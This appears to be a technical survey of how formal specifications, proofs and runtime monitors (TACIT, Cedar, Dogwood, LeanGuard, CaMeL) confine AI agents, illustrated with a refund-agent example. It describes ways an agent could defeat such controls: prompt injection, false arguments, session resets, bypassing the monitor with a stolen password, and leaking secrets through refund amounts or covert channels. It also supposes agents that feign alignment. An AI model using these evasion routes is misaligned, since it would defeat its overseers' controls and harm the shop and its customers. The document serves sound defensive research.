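# Where residual risk goes when AI agent behavior is confined by formal specifications

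## What a formal guarantee promises and where it stops

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending mail, editing files, running commands or paying out money, and other software carries them out. The model chooses at run time, often after reading text from strangers, so its developers cannot list in advance everything it will try. They can still confine the agent by writing down exactly which actions it may take and putting a checking program between it and the outside world to block the rest. Some developers also prove mathematically that no forbidden action can get past the check. Each proof depends on certain conditions, and harm can still occur where a condition fails or where the written rule was wrong.

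For example, a shop might let an agent handle refunds. A customer logs in and describes a problem, and the agent can call a tool that takes an order number and an amount. The shop's rule is "refund only the customer's own order, and never more than its price". A small program between the agent and the payment system looks up the order in each call and allows the call only if the logged-in customer owns the order and the amount does not exceed the price.

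### Specification, proof and monitor

The shop's English sentence is a requirement. A formal specification puts it in a form that a program can evaluate: for every refund of amount a on order o that the payment system carries out for customer c, owner(o) = c and a ≤ price(o). This makes clear what the rule permits, though people may still dispute whether it permits the right things. Longer specifications are hard to read. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved its C code correct. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it.

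A machine-checked proof shows that a system meets its specification, and a program called a proof checker has verified every step. Murray and van Oorschot stress that the proof applies to a formal model of the system, a mathematical description of how the code behaves, and not to the physical computer. *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), reports that the proofs for seL4 had reached 480,000 lines by 2014, including specifications. The checker can be far smaller. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives about 400 lines for the core of HOL Light, a well-known proof tool. A type checker, which rejects programs that break the rules of a programming language, does the same job for types.

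The program that guards the payment system is a reference monitor, which receives every security-relevant action and allows or blocks it. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force that set three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson checked a commercial Honeywell system of the time against these requirements. Its operating system suspended the memory checks while it worked on a user's behalf, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely.

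Complete mediation requires every effect to pass through the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) extends this requirement beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and adds that the system needs a foolproof way to identify who makes each request. Every refund must therefore pass through the shop's monitor, including those that staff issue while the main system is down, and the monitor must correctly identify the customer in the conversation.

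### The conditional form of a guarantee

A proof covers only some of the code, and the rest lies outside the verification boundary. The trusted computing base is everything unproved that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee depends on it. Ringer and colleagues divide it into formal models of components, such as a processor; components without any formal model, such as the operating system; and the tools that check the proofs. It also includes glue code, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the operating system, the network, a database or the language model. In the shop, glue code turns the text of the agent's call into the fields that the monitor compares, and passes approved calls to the payment system.

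An environment assumption is a condition that the proof takes for granted about the world outside the verified part, such as the prices in the shop's database being right. Murray and van Oorschot sort these assumptions by who can control them. An operator can control how the system is configured, but nobody controls what attackers can do or whether the hardware meets its specification. Anderson had already named several things that must be provided outside a reference monitor: user identification, physical security, protected communications and hardware that does not fail.

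Write E for the environment assumptions, T for the trusted components and S for the specification. Every formal guarantee then has the same form:

**If E holds and T works, then every run of the system satisfies S.**

The developers of verified systems often publish E and T in detail. The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code for one processor family and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code are correct, that the hardware works correctly, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory (seL4, *What the Proofs Assume*). *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents whose core is proved in Lean, a proof assistant. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies, the code that carries messages to and from the core, the Lean compiler, or the tools. These must be trusted, and the tools must do exactly what their declarations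 state. The theorems also assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

Whether a condition belongs under E or T is partly a matter of convention. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes complete mediation a condition of its theorems, which would put it under E. *Kairos* (2026), a design that seals the agent off and lets effects out only through a monitor, counts the sealing layer as part of the trusted computing base, which would put it under T. Either choice works as long as the condition appears under one of them.

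None of these conditions requires the agent to behave well, which is why the question matters for capable agents. The theorem in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* holds even if an attacker has planted instructions in what the agent reads, or if the agent only pretends to share its developers' aims. *Kairos* likewise allows for an agent that tries to mislead the monitor. Such a guarantee appeals to developers who cannot be sure what a capable agent will attempt, but it depends entirely on E, T and the wording of S. Rushby notes that penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, aim at a proof's assumptions because they consider them the most attractive targets. An agent might do the same, and whether that changes the risk is a question for theory.

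### A bound on the remaining risk

The conditional form leads directly to a bound on residual risk, the probability of harm that remains after the proof has succeeded. Fix a period, say one year of the shop's business, and let "harm" mean that the shop or a customer suffers a loss because of something the agent did. Either S holds throughout the year or it does not, so

P(harm) = P(harm and S holds) + P(harm and S fails).

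The probability of harm together with a failure of S cannot exceed the probability that S fails. By the guarantee, S can fail only if E fails or T fails, and the probability that at least one of them fails is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Hence

**P(harm) ≤ P(harm and S holds) + P(E fails) + P(T fails).**

The derivation does not require the failures to be independent. If one event, such as an intruder taking over the server, breaks both E and T, the sum counts it twice, which only makes the bound looser. The bound is also loose because it treats every failed assumption as if it led to harm.

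P(harm and S holds) is the probability of harm that the rule permits. Some of that harm comes from loopholes in the rule. Some has nothing to do with refunds: the agent may give one customer another's address, which a specification about payments doesn't prevent. In the extreme case, the specification is vacuous and constrains nothing. If the shop's rule governs a tool named "refund" but the tool's real name is "issue_refund", S always holds and this term equals the total probability of harm.

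P(E fails) is hard to estimate because the list of assumptions may be incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement because proving it means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. They also warned that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them. The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people must validate them by means other than proof.

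P(T fails) covers failures in the glue code, the operating system, the compiler and the proof checker. These are ordinary programs that people can test, review and, in principle, prove correct.

The proof shows that the verified code itself cannot break the rule while E and T are in order. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Source of harm in one year (illustrative numbers) | Monitor without a proof | Monitor with a proof |
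|---|---|---|
| Harm although S holds | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| An environment assumption fails | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Glue code or another unproved component fails | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| The proof checker accepts a wrong proof | none | 0.1% |
| The monitor's own code breaks the rule | 10.0% | 0% |
| Upper bound on P(harm) | 16.9% | 7.0% |

With these figures, the proof cuts the bound by more than half, to 7.0 percent. A flawless checker would then lower it only to 6.9 percent, whereas a better rule that cut the top row to 0.5 percent would halve it again.

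The closest published precedent is Rushby's inequality, developed from an idea of Bev Littlewood's: the probability that software fails is smaller than the probability that it is imperfect. Perfect software, in this sense, never fails however long it runs, which requires correct requirements as well as correct code. Rushby suggested that, with careful checking, an assessor might put the chance of a flaw in the formal statements at about 1 in 10,000, the chance of a gap in what the analysis covers at about the same, and the chance that the proof tool is wrong at 1 in 100,000 or less. These are degrees of belief, not measured rates, and Rushby had small, simple safety software in mind. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that such estimates are workable without large amounts of data to test them against. Their objection applies to any numbers put into the bound, but the inequality holds without them.

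### Four ways for the refund agent to fail

The agent requests an 80-dollar refund on a customer's 80-dollar order three times, perhaps because the customer keeps insisting that the money has not arrived. The monitor allows each request because it does not exceed the order's price. The shop has now paid out 240 dollars, and S held throughout. The shop meant to limit the total refunded on an order to its price, but the rule it wrote limits only each individual refund.

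Published policies have gaps of this kind. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Amazon's documentation for a service that controls agents' tool calls, uses a refund tool as its example. The written requirement is "$500 or less", but the formal rule requires an amount below 500, so it errs on the side of caution and refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule also checks only the amount in the current call, so the one user it authorizes could issue $499 refunds one after another. Nothing in the stated requirements forbids this, so the fault, if it is one, is in the requirements rather than their translation. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems and holds that formal verification cannot address them.

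The shop can fix its rule by limiting the total refunded on each order, which requires the monitor to keep a record of earlier calls. The monitor that Shivakumar and colleagues built does this by giving each permission a quota that calls use up. It deducts from the quota before the tool runs, so a failed payment still counts, and an honest customer's retry may be blocked. Tightening a rule can also take several attempts. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to one person, once. A policy that allowed only public data to be sent to her also allowed public text unrelated to the report. They added a rule that the text must come out of the approved filter, but an attacker's text that had gone through the same filter still passed. They had to add another rule, about what goes into the filter, to block it.

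The agent requests an 80-dollar refund on order 10425, which belongs to someone else and cost 15 dollars. Because of a bug, the glue code copies only the first four digits of the order number into the form that the monitor reads. The monitor looks up order 1042, finds that it belongs to the customer and cost 80 dollars, and approves the refund. The glue code then forwards the agent's original text, and the payment system refunds 80 dollars on order 10425. This is a failure of T, because the monitor worked correctly but was given the wrong order number.

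*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a real bug of the same kind in Verdi, a verified system that keeps copies of data in sync across several servers. Verdi's code for receiving clients' requests was unproved, and its developers had assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a whole request. Sometimes the call returned only part of one, and the server crashed when it tried to decode the fragment.

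Agents that type commands into a terminal make the translation harder. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for such agents, points out that earlier monitors assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets. Its monitor uses one engine to infer what a command would do and a second, proved engine to apply the policy. If the inference is wrong, the proved engine applies the policy to a wrong description of the command, much like the shop's monitor with order 1042.

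**The environment.** The shop's staff can issue refunds by hand on a web page, and the password is in a file that the agent can read. The agent logs in and refunds 300 dollars. The monitor never receives the call, so complete mediation fails, and so does E. *Kairos* guards against this by placing the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts inside one sealed unit, so the same monitor checks payments from scripts and tool calls. The connection to the company that runs the model is still exempt, and the design assumes that this company does not collude with an attacker.

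False data can also break E. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a compromised address directory that returns the wrong recipient while the monitor correctly enforces its rule. In the shop, a clerk who types a price of 800 dollars instead of 80 would have the same effect. Timing can break E too. Suppose the shop has repaired its rule to limit the total refunded, assuming that calls arrive one at a time. If two requests arrive together, the monitor finds no earlier refund for either, and the shop pays twice.

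A bug in the proof checker can let a faulty monitor be certified. Suppose the monitor stores amounts in cents in a field that counts to 65,535 and then restarts from zero. A request for 735.36 dollars is 73,536 cents, which the field records as 8,000 cents, or 80 dollars. The monitor approves it for the 80-dollar order, and the payment system pays the full 735.36 dollars. A sound proof checker would have rejected any proof that this code enforces the rule. A checker that mishandles computer arithmetic might accept one, and the shop would then have a certificate for a monitor that admits a forbidden call. Similarly, a faulty type checker might accept a program that exceeds its permissions.

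Rushby observes that newcomers to the field tend to worry most about unsound tools. From personal experience, he ranks errors in the formal statements as the greatest concern, gaps in what the analysis covers second, and unsound tools a distant third. All the major tools had contained flaws by 2009, but he knew of no false result that had reached wider use. The seL4 developers similarly advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble.

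## How types and policies confine an agent

A developer can check an agent's actions before its code runs, when the agent calls a tool, or while data moves between tools. TACIT, a research system for the programming language Scala, checks code before it runs. Cedar, the policy language behind Amazon's agent service, and LeanGuard, a research monitor written in Lean, check individual tool calls. CaMeL tracks data as it moves between tools. Where the check happens determines which harms it can stop and how much falls under the environment assumptions E and the trusted components T.

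### Code that must pass a type checker

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent acts by writing a short Scala program, whereas most agents name a tool and its arguments, one call at a time. The agent sends the program to the TACIT server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server runs the program only if the Scala compiler accepts it. A running program can reach files, the network and other processes only through TACIT's library.

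This type-based confinement relies on capabilities. A capability is a program value that grants a specific permission, such as a handle that lets code write to one file. Code cannot forge a capability, so it can use only those it has received. With Scala's capture checking, an experimental feature of the language, the compiler works out which capabilities each value might use and records them in the value's type. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file f has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `{f}` is the function's capture set and `Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest. A function with an empty capture set is pure, which means it can compute a result but cannot print, save or send anything.

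Suppose the refund shop keeps customers' complaint letters, with addresses and bank details, in a directory it has marked as classified. The agent should summarize a letter for an employee, but the company that hosts the agent's model must not receive the text. When the agent's code reads such a file, the library returns the text in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the code cannot open. The wrapper's `map` method accepts only pure functions. It runs the function on the contents and wraps the result.

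The compiler accepts this program, adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val letter = readClassified("/shop/private/complaint.txt")
  chat("Summarize this letter:", letter)
}
println(summary)
```

The first line requests a capability for the `/shop` directory, which expires when the block ends. The second uses it to read the letter as a sealed value. The `chat` call passes the sealed letter to a second model, which the shop runs and trusts, and seals the summary that comes back. The summary can leave the block because it is a sealed value that carries no capability. The last line writes to two channels. The member of staff sees the summary on a terminal, while the agent receives only the placeholder `Classified(****)`.

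The compiler rejects the next program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val letter = readClassified("/shop/private/complaint.txt")
  letter.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

Inside `map`, the variable `text` holds the plain letter, so printing it would send the letter to the agent and from there to the company that hosts the model. But `println` needs an output capability, so the compiler includes that capability in the capture set of the inner function's type. Because `map` requires an empty capture set, compilation stops with the message that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", and the program never runs. Writing the letter to an ordinary file or posting it to a website would add a different capability to the set and fail in the same way, so the compiler doesn't need a list of suspicious operations.

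Capture sets also stop a program from keeping a permission too long. If the block returned a file handle for later use, the handle's type would include the directory capability, which has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler would reject the code.

All this requires a language without loopholes. Ordinary Scala has features, such as unchecked type casts and reflection, that let code drop a capability from its type. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids these features. Library authors can exempt a module from the restrictions by marking it as safe, but they must then ensure its safety themselves.

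Types do not enforce every restriction. A program may name any path in `/shop`, and the library checks only at run time that the path does not lead outside that directory. The runtime also catches errors and turns them into ordinary values that the library can seal, because a program could try to leak a secret in an error message, and errors such as division by zero can arise almost anywhere.

Odersky and colleagues treat the agent's model as an attacker, along with all code it submits and all text it reads. They trust the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the runtime that executes the compiled code, and the local model. A call to `chat` contacts the local model's service, but the type of `chat` declares no capability. If that service kept letters in memory and used them in later answers, the type checker would not detect this. The compiler's rules also lack a complete soundness proof, because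 no one has yet extended the machine-checked proofs for the basic type system of capture checking to safe mode.

Odersky and colleagues exclude three harms from the guarantee. The agent may still give wrong answers. It may leak information through timing, for example by making a pure function run longer when a letter contains a certain word. And once a program launches an external command, the types no longer constrain it, which leaves only a list of permitted commands as protection. Odersky and colleagues suggest limiting this list to specific safe commands, such as the Scala build tool `sbt`. But `sbt` executes code in a project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files and call `sbt` can run code that the type checker never examined. Where security is critical, Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox, an isolated environment enforced by the operating system.

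Confinement also requires complete mediation, which the operator has to arrange. Coding agents such as Claude Code can connect to TACIT without modification, but they have their own tools for reading files and running commands. If the operator leaves those tools on, the agent can open the complaint letter without writing any Scala.

Types alone would not enforce the shop's refund rule. TACIT would offer refunds as a Scala method that takes an order number and an amount. The amount is typed as a number, so a refund of 8,000 dollars on an 80-dollar order would pass the type check. Odersky and colleagues consider the library the natural place for run-time checks on such operations, but leave those checks to future work. Policy languages can express limits of this kind.

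### Rules at a gateway

In policy-based confinement, the agent makes its ordinary tool calls and a separate program decides whether to allow each one. Amazon offers this in AgentCore, its service for running agents. A gateway between the agent and remote tools passes each call to a policy engine, which checks it against access rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. The feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*.

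A Cedar rule permits or forbids a call. It names a user, a tool and a resource, and it may add conditions on the user's attributes or the call's arguments. The engine allows a call if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, so it denies everything when there are no rules. The order of the rules does not matter. The language has no loops and stores no state, so identical requests always get the same answer, as AWS explains in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

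These restrictions make the rules easy to analyze. Software can translate a set of Cedar rules into logical formulas and search for mistakes before anyone deploys them. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. Because forbid rules override permit rules, gold customers can't get any refund, and the analysis reports the conflict. It also finds conditions that are always true or never true, and it can determine whether an edit makes a policy more permissive. AgentCore also checks the rules against the list of actual tools, which should catch a rule that never applies because it governs "refund" when the tool's name is "issue_refund". None of these checks can reveal that the shop wanted a different limit from the one it wrote.

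NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. One reason, according to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), is that policy comparison is decidable, which means an algorithm can always determine whether one policy allows more than another.

What a rule can enforce depends on where its data comes from. AWS distinguishes the user's attributes, which come from a login token that the model cannot alter, from the call's arguments, which the model writes. When an argument is an instruction, such as the amount to refund, the agent gains nothing from a false value as long as the tool pays exactly the amount that the rule limits. But when an argument states a fact, a false value can defeat the rule. One of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the call's arguments. An agent could satisfy the rule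 by supplying a recent date for an old order, and then only a check in the refund tool itself could stop the payment. The shop's rule has the same problem because it needs the order's owner and price. If the agent supplies them, the rule only checks that the agent's claims are consistent with one another.

Cedar's proofs cover its engine, not the rules people write for it. In *Cedar*, Hicks describes how the developers prove properties of a model of the engine in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and test the production code against that model. AgentCore users also trust the gateway, the login tokens and the tools. AgentCore enforces policies only on calls that pass through the gateway.

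### A decision procedure with a proof

In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a program called the adapter, rather than the agent, supplies the facts for each decision. When the agent proposes a call, the adapter reads the relevant records from the company's database, checks the form of the arguments and derives the inputs to the rules. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note that the customer has already agreed has no effect on the decision.

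LeanGuard decides in a context x, which consists of the proposed call, the adapter's facts and the history H of earlier events. A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. Only those that apply to the call count, and the admission formula is

**allow(x) ⇔ (∃p ∈ Permits: p(x)) ∧ (∀r ∈ Requirements: r(x)) ∧ (∀f ∈ Forbids: ¬f(x)) ∧ ErrorFree(x).**

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and the evaluation finishes without an error. The last condition guards against missing data. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on orders with a fraud flag, and the flag is missing from the record. An evaluator that treated "missing" as "no flag" could let the refund through. LeanGuard counts the missing flag as an error and denies the call.

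In simplified notation, the shop's rule becomes

```
permit   tool = issue_refund
require  owner(order) = customer
require  amount ≤ price(order)
```

Here `owner` and `price` come from the database and `customer` from the login, so the agent controls only the order number and the amount.

Rules can also refer to the past. LeanGuard has three operators for this: PREVIOUS (a condition held at the previous event), ONCE (a matching event occurred earlier) and SINCE (a condition has held ever since some event). For example, a rule can require the agent to have read an order's status before changing the order. A rule can restrict each operator to a time window or to events that concern the same order, customer or conversation.

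Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of such rules twice, first through the program that evaluates them and then through a translation into temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about the order of events. The translation uses an existing Lean library. It lists the history from the newest event to the oldest, so that operators designed for the future can describe the past. For example, "once" becomes "eventually". The central theorem is that, for every rule and history, the program returns true exactly when the translation holds. Further theorems extend this result to the full admission formula. Lean checks all the proofs when developers build the policy, so no proof search delays a tool call.

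The theorem rules out a class of bugs that testers could easily miss, such as an evaluator that miscounts a time window nested inside another. It does not show whether the rules are right. For the three customer-service policies, an AI-based tool drafted the rules from the written policies and people corrected them. The 45 rules cover 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, which is far shorter than the seL4 specification, so a reviewer can read all of it.

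The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the database's contents accurately and that every tool call with consequences passes through the monitor. Customer consent is harder to establish. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action, with its arguments and the state of the records at the time, and accepts it only once. The proof covers the check that such a confirmation exists and is unused, but not the step that turns a customer's words in a chat into a confirmation record. Since LeanGuard checks only tool calls, an agent can still do harm through what it writes to the customer, for example by misstating a bill.

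### Rules with and without memory

The three-line refund rule still has the loophole that lets the agent refund the same order repeatedly. To close it, the shop replaces the last line with a cumulative cap:

```
require  amount + refunded(order, H) ≤ price(order)
```

The function `refunded` adds up all earlier refunds on the order that the monitor has allowed, except those recorded as failed. On an 80-dollar order, the monitor allows a first refund of 50 dollars. It rejects a second request for 50 dollars because the total would reach 100, but it would allow a request for 30.

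LeanGuard's temporal operators cannot add, so the shop would have to write `refunded` as an ordinary Lean function. The central theorem holds whatever that function computes. If the function left out refunds made under the tool's old name, Lean would still accept every proof and the shop would still overpay. Lean allows theorems about the same code that runs, so the shop could separately prove that the function adds correctly, but someone would have to think of doing so.

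LeanGuard writes a reservation for a payment into the history before the tool runs, so the next decision takes account of the payment while it is still under way. If the outcome remains unknown, the reservation stays in effect.

Cedar cannot express a cumulative cap, because each decision depends on only one request. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's earlier calls, including counts and running totals. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an AWS example in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive together under a cap of 5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requests makes it deny the third.

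The same problem appears to affect one of the patterns in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. The pattern is meant to limit an approval to one transfer, and it permits a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the approval. Two transfers sent at the same moment would both satisfy that condition, since neither has completed when the engine decides. LeanGuard avoids this by using up the permission when it dispatches the call.

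AgentCore also limits how much history a rule can use. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history covers one session, a time window can last at most 24 hours, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. Adding or changing a temporal rule invalidates open sessions, so every caller then starts with an empty history. A caller can also get an empty history by starting a new session. AWS warns that callers can reset rate limits this way, and it describes the limits as a way to shape cooperative behavior rather than a security control. A session total cannot enforce the shop's cap, which has to apply for the life of the order, because a customer could collect 80 dollars in one session on Monday and another 80 in a new session on Tuesday.

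Adding memory also reduces assurance. Cedar's automated analysis isn't available for rules with temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason. The rules also need a reliable log, with correct times, authenticated events and strict separation between customers. A company that moves from Cedar to Dogwood can close the repeated-refund loophole, at least within a session, but it gives up a tool for finding mistakes in its rules and adds the log to its trusted computing base.

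Some companies could keep the running total in the order database instead. The rule would then need only the current total for each order, not the history. This works across sessions and days, provided the database updates the total before the monitor checks the next request.

### Tracking where data came from

A refund rule checks the order and the amount but not who chose them. That matters in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this attack by separating the plan from the data. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its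 sources and permitted recipients, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

Suppose an employee of the shop writes, "Give the customer who sent the latest complaint letter the refund it asks for." The planner writes a program that fetches the letter, has the second model extract the order number and the amount, and calls the refund tool. The letter contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The instruction has no effect, because the program contains no step that sends email and the letter cannot add one.

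The letter can still influence the values. If it says 800 dollars instead of 80, the program passes 800 to the refund call. The number's label shows that it came from the letter, but the interpreter can block the call only if someone has written a policy against amounts from letters. CaMeL also trusts the person who makes the request. At the shop, that person is usually the customer, whom the refund rule is supposed to restrain, so the shop would still need the rule.

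According to Odersky and colleagues, who developed the competing design TACIT, CaMeL tracks data at run time, while TACIT analyzes code before it runs to track what the code can do. CaMeL excludes user-defined and recursive functions from the agent's programs to make its tracking workable, whereas TACIT allows them. Odersky and colleagues also object that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. This can happen when a staff member asks a follow-up question. If the planner receives the earlier answer as part of the conversation, the interpreter can no longer identify which words came from the letter. TACIT keeps classified text out of the conversation.

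TACIT has the opposite weakness. Its agent reads unclassified text directly, and Odersky and colleagues accept that planted instructions may influence it. The type checker limits the agent to the capabilities it holds, but if those include issuing refunds, a hostile product review could still cause it to issue one. CaMeL would prevent the review from affecting which tool the agent calls.

### Assumptions side by side

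The designs differ most in what has to be trusted. Each also needs the operator to block every other way for the agent to produce the same effect.

| Design | What it proves or checks | What it trusts | What it assumes about other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | The compiler checks every program before it runs. Proofs cover the basic type system but not safe mode. | Scala compiler, TACIT library, runtime, local model | The agent has no tools outside the TACIT server, and permitted commands do no harm. |
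| Cedar in AgentCore | The engine checks every call on its own. Proofs cover a model of the engine, and analysis finds conflicts between rules. | Gateway, production code of the engine, login tokens, tools, any facts that the agent supplies as arguments | Every call passes through the gateway. |
| Dogwood in AgentCore | The engine checks each call against the session's history, without Cedar's analysis of temporal rules. | The same components, plus the event log and the session identifiers | Every call passes through the gateway, in one AWS account and Region, and callers do not open new sessions to escape a limit. |
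| LeanGuard | Proofs show that the decision procedure matches its temporal-logic meaning for every policy and history. | Adapter, functions that the rules use, consent records, Lean and its compiler | Every tool call with consequences passes through the monitor. Harm through written replies lies outside the guarantee. |
| CaMeL | The interpreter checks the labels on data before each tool call, without a machine-checked proof. | Interpreter, data policies, the user's request and the planner's reading of it | Only the interpreter can call tools, and untrusted text does not return to the planner. |

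## What theory says a monitor or type system can rule out

Even a monitor without bugs can't enforce some rules. A monitor such as Cedar or LeanGuard decides while the agent acts, so it can use what the agent has done so far, but not what the agent will do next or would have done with different data. A type checker examines a whole program before it runs and can reason about every possible run, but it rejects some harmless programs. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits between 1973 and 2009 for ordinary untrusted programs. The limits also apply to AI agents because the arguments don't depend on how a program chooses its actions.

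### Secrets that leave through permitted actions

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program needs the data to do its job, so blocking unauthorized access to files is not enough. A customer who gets wrong results can use them as evidence in a claim against the owner, but a leak usually leaves no sign that it happened.

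Lampson's examples start with obvious routes, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner reads later. Less obviously, the program could encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner gets a copy. If the system locks files in use, the program could hold a file open to signal a 1 or close it to signal a 0, and an accomplice could read the signal by trying to open the same file. The program could also alternate between computing and using the disk while an accomplice measures how fast the machine runs. Noise slows this method down, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the program has any effect on the machine's speed. The bill is a legitimate channel, while Lampson called a path that nobody intended for communication, such as the machine's speed, a covert channel.

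A refund is also a legitimate channel that can leak information. Suppose an attacker has a real 80-dollar order at the shop and plants an instruction for the agent to reveal a four-digit code from another customer's record. The monitor blocks any email that contains the code. But the refund rule allows any amount from 1 cent to 80 dollars, so the amount of one refund can take 8,000 values and carry almost 13 bits, slightly less than a four-digit code needs. A cumulative cap of 80 dollars barely limits the information if the agent may split the money into any number of refunds. Each of the 8,000 cents then either completes a refund or does not, which gives 2^8000 possible patterns, enough for about 1,000 characters of text. If the shop allows only one refund per order, in whole dollars, 81 possibilities remain (counting no refund), or just over 6 bits.

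Lampson's simplest remedy, forbidding the program to call any other program, is impractical. The alternative is to let the customer determine everything that the program could use as a signal. For example, the customer can work out the bill in advance from published prices. In the shop, the payment system would compute each refund from a fixed formula, so the agent could not affect the amount. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add needless disk operations. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson suggested that customers who can tolerate some leakage only limit how much information a channel can carry. All these remedies require a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. The Spectre attacks of 2018, for example, used a channel that processor designers had overlooked.

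### What a monitor can decide from a single run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and stop it before a violation. Write P(σ) for "the monitor accepts run σ". Such a monitor has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own. A system satisfies the policy exactly when P(σ) holds for each of its runs σ.
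- It cannot count on later repair. If it rejects a partial run τ, it must reject every continuation of τ as well, because the program might stop at τ.
- It rejects a bad run after finitely many steps. If P(σ) fails, then P already fails for some finite beginning of σ.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which forbid events that occur at an identifiable moment. Schneider concluded that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. "Never refund more than the order's price" is one, because the bad event is a particular payment. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is not, because however long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive later. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything else until the customer has received the service, but it cannot make the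 seller provide it.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. If the shop promises each refund within 14 days, a violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gives exact conditions for when a policy is enforceable. For example, the shop's monitor can prevent a refund, but it can only observe the arrival of an email with hostile instructions.

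One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything. But the policy works only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Schneider warns that there may be many, some of them deep inside the system, and that the policy's author must identify them all.

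### Secrets and pairs of runs

A rule against leaking secrets applies to sets of runs rather than single runs, so it is not a safety property. Suppose an agent reads a customer's record that contains a hidden fraud flag, then writes "Thanks for your message" if the flag is off and "Thank you for your message" if it is on. Either reply looks harmless on its own, so a monitor that observes only one run would not block it. Detecting the leak requires comparing the reply with what the agent would have written if the flag had been different.

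Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such rules their name. An ordinary property sorts individual runs into good and bad, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are good. A hyperproperty applies to the system's whole set of runs. One version of secrecy, called observational determinism, can be written with ≈ for "looks the same to an outsider":

**For all runs t and t′ of the system: if t and t′ start in states that look the same, then t ≈ t′.**

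The two runs in the example start in states that differ only in the hidden flag, so an outsider should not be able to tell them apart. The different greetings break this rule. An upper limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

A monitor can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule, as Schneider points out. If the rule stops the agent from sending anything after it reads a secret, the agent cannot put the secret in a message. But then it cannot answer a customer's question about an order, because it has to read the customer's record first.

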